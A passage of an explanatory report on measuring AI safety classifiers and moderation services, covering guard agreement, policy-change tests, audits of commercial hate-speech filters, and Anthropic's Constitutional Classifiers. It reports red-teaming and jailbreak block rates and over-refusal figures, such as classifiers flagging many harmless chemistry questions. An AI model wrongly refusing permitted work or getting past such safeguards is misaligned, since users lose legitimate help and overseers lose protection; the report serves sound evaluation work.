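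The report gives the 8-billion-parameter guard an average of 90.0 on English prompts, but it picks the better mode separately for each benchmark. Someone who doesn't know in advance which mode will score better gains much less from having two. Strict mode alone averages 86.2 and loose mode alone averages 86.3, both slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Benchmark scores compare each guard with a set of labels. To compare guards with each other, researchers count how often their verdicts match.

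Suppose guards A and B apply the same policy to the same 1,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. Each guard misses 40 harmful messages and flags 40 harmless ones, but the two never misclassify the same message. Both have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| A doesn't flag | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

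The guards agree on 840 messages, so raw agreement is 84%. That sounds high, but two guards that each flagged 20% of messages at random would already agree 68% of the time, mostly because neither flags much. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

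Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If A and B had failed on exactly the same messages, kappa would be 1, although neither guard would be more accurate. If their errors were independent, kappa would be about 0.56.

Now suppose that neither guard makes any errors. Both policies forbid the same 120 messages, but A's also forbids 80 messages with medical advice, and B's also forbids 80 with profanity. The table and kappa are the same as before. Agreement statistics therefore can't distinguish errors from policy mismatches without further information about the items.

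### Three guards on the same answers

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) measured agreement between guards while studying chatbots that look things up in a collection of documents. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models, without documents and with three kinds of Wikipedia document. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma judged the answers.

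The guards flagged similar shares of the answers: 14.1% for Llama Guard, 16.9% for ShieldGemma and 19.6% for WildGuard. But they often flagged different answers. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that include ShieldGemma. These kappas and the flag rates imply raw agreement of about 90% for the first pair and 84% to 86% for the others. Of the answers that Llama Guard flagged, WildGuard flagged about 86% and ShieldGemma about 61%.

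The percentages of answers flagged on particular subjects help to explain why.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |

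ShieldGemma flagged almost nothing on fraud, financial crime or cyberattacks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran it with Google's four published rules, none of which covers these subjects, so this is very probably a policy mismatch.

However, the mismatch accounts for only a minority of the disagreement between ShieldGemma and Llama Guard. On fraud, the two guards disagreed on between 14.6% of the answers (the difference between their flag rates) and 15.0% (the sum). By the same calculation, fraud, financial crimes and cyberattacks together account for between about 21% and 26% of all their disagreements. At least 70% of the disagreements were therefore on other subjects, and ShieldGemma flagged most of those subjects more often than Llama Guard did.

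For example, Llama Guard flagged only half as many answers about chemical weapons as ShieldGemma, even though Meta's policy has a category for such weapons. Llama Guard may have missed some violations. But Meta's rules mostly forbid answers that enable, encourage or endorse a harm, and an encyclopaedic account of a nerve agent arguably does none of these. Without labels under both policies, it is unclear whether the rest of the disagreement comes from error or from a difference in how serious an answer must be to be flagged.

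### Changing the policy and keeping the content

A cleaner experiment uses one guard and one set of items and changes only the rules. If the new rules require a different verdict for an item and the guard repeats its old one, it has made an error under the new rules.

#### New rules and changed rules

*YuFeng-XGuard* ran two tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, several general-purpose models and its own guard. The first, set in e-commerce, added rules to the policy, such as a ban on goods that violate intellectual property rights. The second widened or narrowed existing harm categories.

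| Model | Added rules: recall | Added rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct verdict | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 86% | 100% | 96% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

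When the rules were new, gpt-oss-safeguard missed about a third of the violations but made almost no false flags. When the rules changed a familiar category, it caught nearly every violation but also flagged a lot of content that the new rules allowed. If half of the items in that second test should be flagged, its precision of 52% implies that it flagged about 88% of the allowed items. The equivalent figure for YuFeng-XGuard would be 48%. Both results would make sense if the guards still partly applied the distinctions they learned in training, passing what usually counts as harmless and flagging what usually counts as harmful. Alibaba designed both tests and built one of the guards, so the ranking is less informative than the size of the errors.

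Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 49% on added rules when it gave its verdict directly and 92% when it reasoned first. In the threshold experiments of the previous section, however, reasoning usually lowered recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two findings are compatible because Alibaba tested default verdicts on unfamiliar rules, and a guard may need to reason about a rule it has never seen.

#### How strong the trained habits are

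In *SingGuard*, Ant Group's team measured these tendencies more directly by pairing 2,000 items with temporary sets of rules. Half of the items were unsafe under the guard's default policy and half were safe. For half of each group, one new rule forbade the content, and for the other half no active rule did. The table shows how often the guard gave the correct verdict in its slow mode, which checks the rules one by one.

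| Correct verdict under the temporary rules | Unsafe by default | Safe by default |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, because one new rule forbids the content | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| Allow, because no active rule forbids it | 72.2% | 91.6% |

The guard enforced a new rule 19 points less often when the content was safe by default, and it allowed permitted content 19 points less often when the content was unsafe by default. If it followed only the temporary rules, the two columns would be about the same. The guard's training may not explain the whole gap, because the items in the two columns differ and some new rules may be harder to apply than others. Still, a company that prohibits something normally harmless should expect this guard to miss about 43% of violations.

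Checking the rules one by one took much longer and improved accuracy only slightly. The slow mode took 7.28 seconds per item and was right 74.2% of the time on average, while the fast mode took 0.43 seconds and was right 72.0% of the time. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain, took 0.67 seconds and was right 73.8% of the time.

#### Removing the rule that the content breaks

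In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took items that broke at least one rule on a list, deleted only the broken rules, which made "safe" the correct verdict, and asked each model again. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to accept rules at run time, changed its verdict to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, which has no special guard training, did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first.

When Li and colleagues deleted the whole list instead, all three models passed nearly everything. DynaGuard's decisions therefore depend on whether it has any rules, but seem to depend much less on which rules they are. Another possible explanation is that some items also broke a rule still on the list, so the guard was right to keep flagging them. But that would affect all three models, and DynaGuard did much worse than the other two.

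Li and colleagues developed a guard that reasons in a few internal vectors instead of written words. They report an average accuracy of 84.5% and a speed about 11 times that of Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Its training lists always vary, so the guard can't learn to rely on their order.

#### Scoring pairs of verdicts

Average accuracy can hide the fact that a guard ignores its policy. If a test shows every image twice, once under a policy that forbids it and once under a policy that allows it, a guard that always repeats its first verdict would be right half of the time. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) therefore gives credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right, so this guard would score zero. Even a guard that is right 75% of the time under each policy, with independent errors, would get only 56% of pairs right. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) also tests whether a guard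 follows the policy it is given, by training it on one of five policies and testing it on the others.

### Separating mismatches from errors

The policy-change experiments show that guards make many errors even when the applicable policy is known. They don't show how much of the guards' disagreement on an ordinary benchmark comes from errors. Several experimental designs can help estimate that share, though none gives a complete answer.

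#### Relabelling to each guard's policy

The most direct experiment is to label every item once under each guard's policy. If each guard matches the labels for its policy and the two still disagree, the cause is a policy mismatch. This labelling is expensive, and the result depends on how well each written policy describes what the developer wanted. Using a language model as the labeller is cheaper, but it may miss the same things the guards miss.

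#### Restricting the test to shared categories

Researchers can instead drop the categories that one policy omits. The figures from Indira Saravanan and Fraser suggest that this would remove some of the disagreement between ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, but leave most of it. The remaining disagreement would still include both classifier errors and policy differences within a category. For example, two rules on weapons can set different standards for how much detail is dangerous.

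Guards from one family share a policy, so a difference in policy can't explain differences between their scores. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) ran three sizes of ShieldGemma on 50 responses to jailbreaks that experts had confirmed as successful attacks. The 2-billion-parameter version caught 34% of them, the 9-billion-parameter version none and the 27-billion-parameter version 46%. This spread comes either from the guards' accuracy or from how the testers set them up, and the score of exactly zero is a reason to check for a faulty set-up.

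#### Changing something that shouldn't matter

If a change to the input leaves the policy and the content the same, any change in the verdict is an error. Li and colleagues tested guards with each list of rules in its original order, reversed and shuffled. DynaGuard's verdicts on the same item were consistent 87% of the time, Qwen3-4B's 80%, and those of GuardReasoner, a small guard that reasons before it answers, 66%. Shuffling lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% but raised GuardReasoner's from 60.7% to 67.1%. Policy mismatch therefore cannot explain all disagreement between guards, because a guard whose verdict changes with rule order on one item in eight will also disagree with other guards.

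A reasoning guard can also give a verdict that contradicts its own reasoning. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found cases where the reasoning identified a harmful request but the verdict was "safe", and others where the reasoning supported allowing a request but the guard flagged it. These can be counted as errors without knowing anyone else's policy.

#### Reviewing disputed items

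Reviewing only the items on which guards disagree saves most of the labelling. In the worked example, people would read 160 messages instead of 1,000. Astroware used a similar design to review disputed benchmark labels, but judged them only by its own policy. In a fair review, people would judge separately whether an item breaks guard A's policy, guard B's policy and the policy of the company that wants to use the guards.

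Reviewing only the items on which guards disagree also misses those on which every guard makes the same mistake. Indira Saravanan and Fraser read answers that gave the requested harmful information but were not judged unsafe, and found some that the guards probably should have flagged, typically about historical events and nonviolent crimes.

### How much people disagree

Human annotators also disagree, so their labels can't settle every dispute between guards. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label responses produced by nine attack methods, using the MLCommons policy that Llama Guard is also based on. The annotators' kappa was 0.786, which means that two of them would agree on about 89% of the responses if half were harmful.

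That is higher than any of the three kappas between guards in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, but the material was different, so the comparison is rough. The annotators also shared a written policy, but the guards did not. Even so, the annotators disagreed often enough that some of a guard's apparent errors will be items on which a second annotator would have agreed with it. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the majority label from several annotators, or by reporting scores separately for the items on which all annotators agree.

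### Combining guards

Someone with two guards can block a message if either flags it or only if both do. The better method depends on why the guards disagree. The table below shows the results of both methods on the 1,000 messages from the worked example.

| Cause of the disagreement | Guard A alone | Either guard flags | Both guards flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors under the same policy | Recall 80%, false positives 5% | Recall 100%, false positives 10% | Recall 60%, false positives 0% |
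| Different policies, and the user wants A's | Recall 100%, false positives 0% | Recall 100%, false positives 10% | Recall 60%, false positives 0% |
| Different policies, and the user wants to block everything that either forbids | Recall 71%, false positives 0% | Recall 100%, false positives 0% | Recall 43%, false positives 0% |

When both guards apply the same policy but make errors, combining them reduces one kind of error and increases the other, much as changing the threshold does. When the user wants only A's policy, adding B only makes the results worse. When the user wants to enforce both lists of prohibitions, blocking on any flag works perfectly in this example, because each guard covers what the other omits. With real guards, the false positives from each would also add up.

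A majority vote among three guards works badly in a category that one of their policies omits. If three guards each catch 80% of harmful items independently, the vote catches 90%. If one guard never flags the category, the other two must both catch an item, and recall falls to 64%. In the three-guard study, ShieldGemma flagged almost no fraud, and the majority vote flagged 13.0% of answers for it, less than either Llama Guard (14.8%) or WildGuard (16.2%) alone.

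The majority in that study flagged 17.4% of all answers. By a calculation from the kappas and flag rates, at least one guard flagged about 26% and all three flagged about 7%. The same answers could therefore make a chatbot look almost four times as dangerous when one guard's flag is enough as when all three must agree.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend using several guards where possible, and choosing ones that fit the application's concerns. Choosing suitable guards should come first. A company can decide which harm categories it cares about, ignore flags in all other categories, and count votes only from guards that cover the category in question. This rules out guards that don't report categories, such as WildGuard.

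Disagreement can also be used to select messages for review. In the worked example, if the guards share a policy, the 160 disputed messages include every error that either guard made, so a slower classifier or a human reviewer could correct them all. If the guards instead make no errors but have different policies, reviewers would have nothing to correct and would be deciding, one message at a time, whether the company allows medical advice and profanity.

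## Outside audits of moderation endpoints and commercial filters

Researchers can run open guard models on their own computers and see how changing the rules affects the results. Commercial services don't give outsiders this access, but outsiders can run a black-box audit by sending a service labelled content and comparing its answers with the labels.

### How a black-box audit works

Auditors collect texts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and send them through the service's API, the interface that customers' software uses. They turn the returned scores into flags and calculate error rates. They can also change one word in a sentence, send it again and see whether the score changes. These are called black-box audits because the auditors can't see the model or its training data, and they often see only part of the policy.

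Auditors of a moderation service have to guess which of its categories correspond to the harm in their labels. A wrong guess produces a policy mismatch that looks like a classifier error. Auditors also have to choose the service's settings, and an error rate measured at the default or strictest setting may not apply to a customer who uses a different one.

Providers update their models, so an audit describes the service only as it was during the test. Fees and rate limits restrict how much auditors can send. At one query per second, a million queries take almost 12 days.

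### Five services and five million queries

The largest such audit is *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). It tested Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Perspective, the toxicity scorer that supplied labels for one of the benchmarks above. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent more than five million English-language queries about hate speech against eight groups.

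The texts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit hate, and HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which uses stereotypes, irony or insinuation and can be expressed without slurs. ToxiGen is partly machine-written. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate first and the false-negative rate second.

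| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The audit's false-negative rate of 33% for OpenAI's endpoint on ToxiGen is probably wrong. Half of the texts are hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false-positive rate of 5.6% imply a false-negative rate of about 54%. The reported F1 is also consistent with 54%.

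No service did well on all four datasets. Amazon had the best results on Civil Comments and SBIC, but it missed half of the hate in ToxiGen. Google had the lowest miss rate on every dataset if OpenAI's ToxiGen figure is corrected, but it also flagged harmless text most often on all four.

A developer's own figures can depend heavily on the test data. Jigsaw, the Google sister company behind Perspective, reports a ROC AUC of 97% to 99% for it on Jigsaw's own held-out test data. ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It needs no threshold, and guessing gives 50%. In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues found 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets.

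### Did the auditors guess the policies right?

Hartmann and colleagues gave each text the highest score it received among the categories that best matched its dataset. The categories they list for Google include health, finance, politics, and religion and belief, all of which a text can discuss without being harmful. If a high religion score counted as hate, neutral sentences about a synagogue would count as false positives for Google.

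Several results suggest that this happened. On ToxiGen, Google did worst on texts about people with disabilities, Jews and Muslims, the groups closest to its health and religion categories. The words that contributed most to its false positives include "tax", "weapon", "hindu" and "mormon". When the team swapped "Muslim" for "Christian", Google's scores showed no large bias against Muslims, which the team found hard to reconcile with the earlier result. The two results are consistent if the religion score caused the flags, since both words are about religion.

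However, Hartmann and colleagues say that Google's false-positive rate stayed high across several configurations. Some of the measured error is therefore probably real, but the figures in the table probably overstate how badly Google's service detects hate speech.

The other services may have a milder version of the same problem. The listed categories for Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective include profanity, and words like "loser" and "coward" helped cause false positives on HateXplain. A service that flags a personal insult can be applying its own category correctly, even though insulting one person isn't hate speech against a group. This may partly explain why every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in that set.

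### Groups hidden by the average

Google's false-positive rate on ToxiGen was 39.1%. The set includes 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and Google flagged 385. Even if those included all 200 hateful texts, Google flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of at least 92.5%. Hartmann and colleagues report rates as high as 99%.

Google's average barely reflects this. The audit includes about 3,900 harmless ToxiGen texts, so if the 200 about Jewish people are among them, leaving those out would lower the average only to about 36%. Whether the cause is the classifier or the choice of categories, a customer who set up the service this way would remove almost everything its users wrote about Jewish people.

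To compare groups, the audit uses pinned ROC AUC, a variant calculated on the texts about one group mixed with an equal number drawn at random from the whole set. These are the results for ToxiGen.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| People with disabilities | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
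| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Latinx people | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

Google and Microsoft have nearly the same overall ROC AUC on this set, 65% and 67%. But Google scores 10 points higher than Microsoft on texts about Asian people and 27 points lower on texts about people with disabilities. OpenAI's endpoint varies the least across groups on this set, with 11 points between its best and worst. It varies more on Civil Comments, from 72% for LGBTQIA+ people to 87% for Latinx people.

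A gap between groups doesn't prove that a service treats them differently, because the harmless texts about one group might be harder to classify. For example, more of them might quote abuse. The audit's second experiment controls for this by changing only the name of the group.

### Swapping one word

Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mention a marginalised group and replaced the term with its dominant counterpart, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". They used 34 pairs of terms, about 25,700 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts from HateXplain. No plausible policy would treat "Being gay is great" as more hateful than "Being straight is great", so a large difference in score between paired sentences is an error.

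Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most, in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised them by 0.24 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, changing "straight" to "gay" in a harmless sentence that scored 0.35 would raise its score to 0.59 and get it blocked.

Amazon gave much higher scores to harmless sentences with Muslim and Jewish terms, but the difference disappeared in hateful sentences. Terms for Latinx people often got lower scores than "white", which may mean that hate against them is easier to miss. OpenAI's endpoint showed the least bias overall.

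The likely cause is training data. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing these identity terms were labeled as hate. A classifier trained on such data can do quite well by treating the term itself as a sign of hate, but it will then wrongly flag people who are talking about themselves.

### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and implicit hate

To find out why particular texts were misclassified, the team hid words one at a time or in groups and measured how the score changed. Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. The table shows the share of each service's false positives that fell into some of these types.

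| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech, which criticises someone else's hate | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slurs, used by the group they once insulted | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Dialect, such as African American English | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
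| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| The researchers thought it was hateful after all | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

These are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech or dialect. If counter-speech made up 1% of the harmless texts and 9% of the false positives, the service would flag it nine times as often as the average harmless text. If it made up 9% of both, the service would flag it at the average rate. The audit shows that these mistakes happen, but it doesn't report how common each type was among all harmless texts, so readers can't calculate a rate for them.

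Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target group by a nickname or a paraphrase. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered scores. The two researchers agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6) and judged 7% to 12% of the apparent misses not to be hateful.

#### OpenAI's current endpoint

The audit lists OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, which OpenAI has since replaced. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran a much narrower test of the current omni-moderation model. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women respectively. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post's use of the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

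Posts that most annotators considered reclaimed often got raised scores for hate and harassment. Many derogatory posts with the slur against women got a hate score near zero. So the old problem persists in both directions, although 300 posts are too few for precise error rates. (The paper also attributes written reasons to the endpoint, which returns only scores, so those results probably came from another model.)

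The annotators had more information than the endpoint, because the question told them to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while the endpoint received only the text. No text classifier can distinguish a friendly post from an abusive one that uses identical words. Even insiders don't always agree, and Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected these labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, question whether community membership alone is enough to establish a reliable standard.

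Rewriting the policy helped only partly. When Chance and Chang changed ShieldGemma's policy to exempt reclaimed language, its scores fell by an average of 0.13 on reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones.

Some differences between services are a matter of policy. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on hate speech concerning 125 groups, and attributes their disagreements to systematic differences in where each sets the boundary of hate speech. The Annenberg School for Communication's account of the study gives the example of a sentence that calls everyone in a group "great people" while using a slur for them. Mistral's moderation endpoint treated the slur as harmful regardless, which would suit a forum that bans slurs outright, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the friendly sentiment.

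### Other languages

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including commercial services, on items in seven Southeast Asian languages, each paired with an English version. On general prompts, the average AUPRC was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and it was lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Human translators had checked the wording and the labels stayed the same, so a policy mismatch is unlikely to explain the drop.

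This average also hides large differences between models. Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 in English to 84.6, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 fell only from 93.9 to 90.4. A company in Bangkok or Manila that compared their English scores would expect a gap of about one point, when the actual gap is nearly six.

The benchmark also has prompts about things people should not do in a particular country. Llama Guard 4 scored 46.0 on these in English and 32.4 in the local languages. The labels for these prompts follow an additional rule, absent from Meta's policy, that content must be culturally appropriate where it is read. Part of the low English score is therefore a policy mismatch, but the further drop of 13.6 points comes with the change of language. The annotators also found these prompts hard and disagreed, for instance, about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family is safe.

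### Three cloud platforms

Companies that rent a language model from a cloud platform usually get the platform's filters with it. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which has an interest in showing that built-in filters are not enough because it sells security products, including some for protecting AI systems, and promotes them on the same page.

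The team sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. The harmless prompts were mostly general knowledge questions, maths problems, and requests for images or Python code, with some innocent uses of words like "kill". The team took the malicious prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks, choosing only those that had already worked on a chatbot. All three platforms ran the same language model, with every filter on its strictest setting. The tests ended before 10 March 2025.

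| Filter on prompts | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Malicious prompts blocked (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) |
| Platform 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) |
| Platform 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) |

Platform 3 blocked two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless ones. Platform 1 looks the most lenient, though it blocked only five fewer harmless prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could be chance. Its recall is also slightly uncertain, because Unit 42 counts 65 malicious prompts as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for.

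Requests to review code accounted for every false positive on Platforms 1 and 2, and 25 of the 131 on Platform 3. Unit 42 suspects that the filters mistake ordinary code for exploits. Maths questions were a larger problem on Platform 3, which blocked 95 of them. A policy is unlikely to forbid maths, so these are classifier errors, unlike many of the disputed flags in the hate speech audit.

These figures understate how well the language model resisted malicious prompts. In a separate test with the prompt filters switched off, it refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts. That left 14 harmful answers for the response filters, which stopped 9, 13 and 8 of them on the three platforms. Fourteen answers are too few to rank the platforms.

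### The providers' side

Providers offer these services as general-purpose tools and leave customers to set the threshold and decide what to do with flagged content. Jigsaw publishes advice on thresholds and discourages customers from removing comments without human review. OpenAI tells customers to choose thresholds carefully. Google warns, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

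Customers can address some of these findings by changing thresholds or ignoring scores they don't need. On ToxiGen, Perspective missed 75% of the hate and flagged 1% of the harmless text, but it ranked the texts fairly well (its ROC AUC was 83%), so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful ones. OpenAI's endpoint could similarly catch more implicit hate, with some false positives. The 13.1% false positive rate that Unit 42 reported comes from the strictest setting, which a customer could relax. Google's customers can ignore the religion and health scores if they are looking only for hate.

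Changing the threshold can't fix the score differences caused by word swaps, though. If "gay" raises the score of a harmless sentence by 0.24, any threshold between the two scores blocks one version and passes the other. Setting the threshold high enough to pass both would also let through more real abuse. Changing the threshold also can't help a service that ranks texts in Tamil less accurately than the same texts in English. Human review helps with false positives, but reviewers who see only flagged texts will never find the implicit hate that the service missed.

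To follow the advice to choose a threshold carefully, customers also need to know the error rates for their own users. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI published no evaluations of fairness between groups, and Amazon and Microsoft gave no guidance on thresholds. A customer can run a small audit instead. It would need about 430 harmless texts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 10%. Sending the texts takes minutes, even at one query per second. Most of the work is finding people from each group to label the texts.

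## Developers' measurements on live traffic

Outside auditors have to test a filter on texts they collect themselves, but a company that runs a chatbot can also count how often its classifiers flag what its customers write. Anthropic has published such counts for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI has published recall and precision figures for the classifiers that guard its models against misuse in biology and computer security.

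### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls its list of permitted and forbidden content a "constitution". The chemical weapons version that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 forbids content about obtaining, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and about getting around export controls. It permits content about ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works. It also permits content about crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier only has to block content about chemical weapons.

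A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each kind of content, and Anthropic has models translate and paraphrase them for variety. The classifiers learn from these examples and a pool of harmless text. Including examples of permitted content improved the classifiers' robustness to attacks by over 40%, because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking it.

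The first system was a prototype for red teaming, in which a company invites people to attack its product and report what works. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic set its thresholds to catch as much as possible. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate too high for a commercial product.

A later system for the same kind of content had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. On a sample of queries from the red-teaming programme, it also let fewer attacks through than the prototype had. Raising the threshold can't explain both improvements, so the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful from harmless content. The comparison somewhat favours the later system, because the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

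Sharma and colleagues then built the version that covers only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The normal approximation they use for error bars gives a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.55 points.

The developers also tested the classifiers on 5,681 attack prompts built with methods that the training data didn't include. Claude alone blocked 14% of the attacks, and Claude with the classifiers blocked 95%, which includes Claude's own refusals. The classifiers stopped about 94% of the attacks that got past Claude alone.

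Sharma and colleagues measured how often a flag comes too late. They took 10,000 responses to attacks, of which the system blocked 96.7%, and cut each response off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, the part the user would have seen was already harmful. Counting these late flags as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to at most about 4.5%.

### Choosing the thresholds

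The system has one threshold for the input classifier and another for the output classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of the two and kept the one with the highest recall on attack prompts that satisfied three limits:

- On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 points to the false-positive rate on conversations with several turns.
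- On single WildChat questions, the false-positive rate of the whole system could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

The thresholds have to be chosen together because a flag from either classifier blocks the exchange. If the input classifier uses 0.3 of the permitted 0.5 points, the output classifier has only about 0.2 points left, plus the share of exchanges that both classifiers flag. Searching over both thresholds shows which split of the 0.5 points stops the most attacks.

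This procedure sets a fixed limit on false alarms, whereas the cost rule weighs each false alarm against a miss. The procedure therefore works with uncalibrated scores, and Anthropic doesn't have to decide how many mistaken refusals one missed attack is worth. The drawback is that the thresholds don't depend on how common attacks are. If attacks on Claude became ten times more frequent, the cost rule would lead to flagging more readily, but this procedure would give the same thresholds.

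It also relies on WildChat resembling Claude's own traffic. The 0.38-point increase on Claude.ai is within the 0.5-point limit, so the two were similar enough in this case.

### Chemistry questions

The average error rate on Claude.ai is low, but error rates are much higher for people who ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical weapons classifiers on questions from two academic tests and on real conversations.

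| Material | Flagged by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more refusals than without classifiers |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, beyond those that Claude refused itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The constitution permits ordinary chemistry and forbids only work on specific weapons, so most of the flags on GPQA are presumably errors under Anthropic's own policy. A classifier that can't process advanced synthesis questions well can't easily distinguish those about drugs from those about nerve agents. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same recall, which supports this explanation. But Sharma and colleagues compared the sizes with recall fixed at only 20%, far below what a deployed system needs, and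 the benefit of a larger classifier might differ at higher recall.

The 1,000 WildChat conversations are better evidence about real users than exam questions are. Claude alone refused 3.6% of them, so adding the classifiers nearly doubled the refusals. A company that sells a chatbot to chemistry departments would probably see the classifiers add refusals at a rate closer to 3.4% than to 0.38%, and higher if its users ask questions as hard as those in GPQA.

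Chemistry probably doesn't account for all the mistaken refusals, though. At a rate of 3.4%, chemistry conversations would have to make up about 11% of Claude.ai traffic to produce the whole 0.38-point increase. Some of the other flags may come from Anthropic's instruction that the input classifier flag any conversation it can't understand at all. A flag on garbled but innocent text would be correct under that rule.

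### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

The first classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues sought to make them cheaper and harder to fool. They compared four systems, beginning with their own version of the 2025 design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and responses.

The second system replaces both with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the response in batches of tokens as Claude generates it, each time together with the prompt. It uses 50% more compute than the older design because a larger model now processes the responses.

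#### The two-stage cascade

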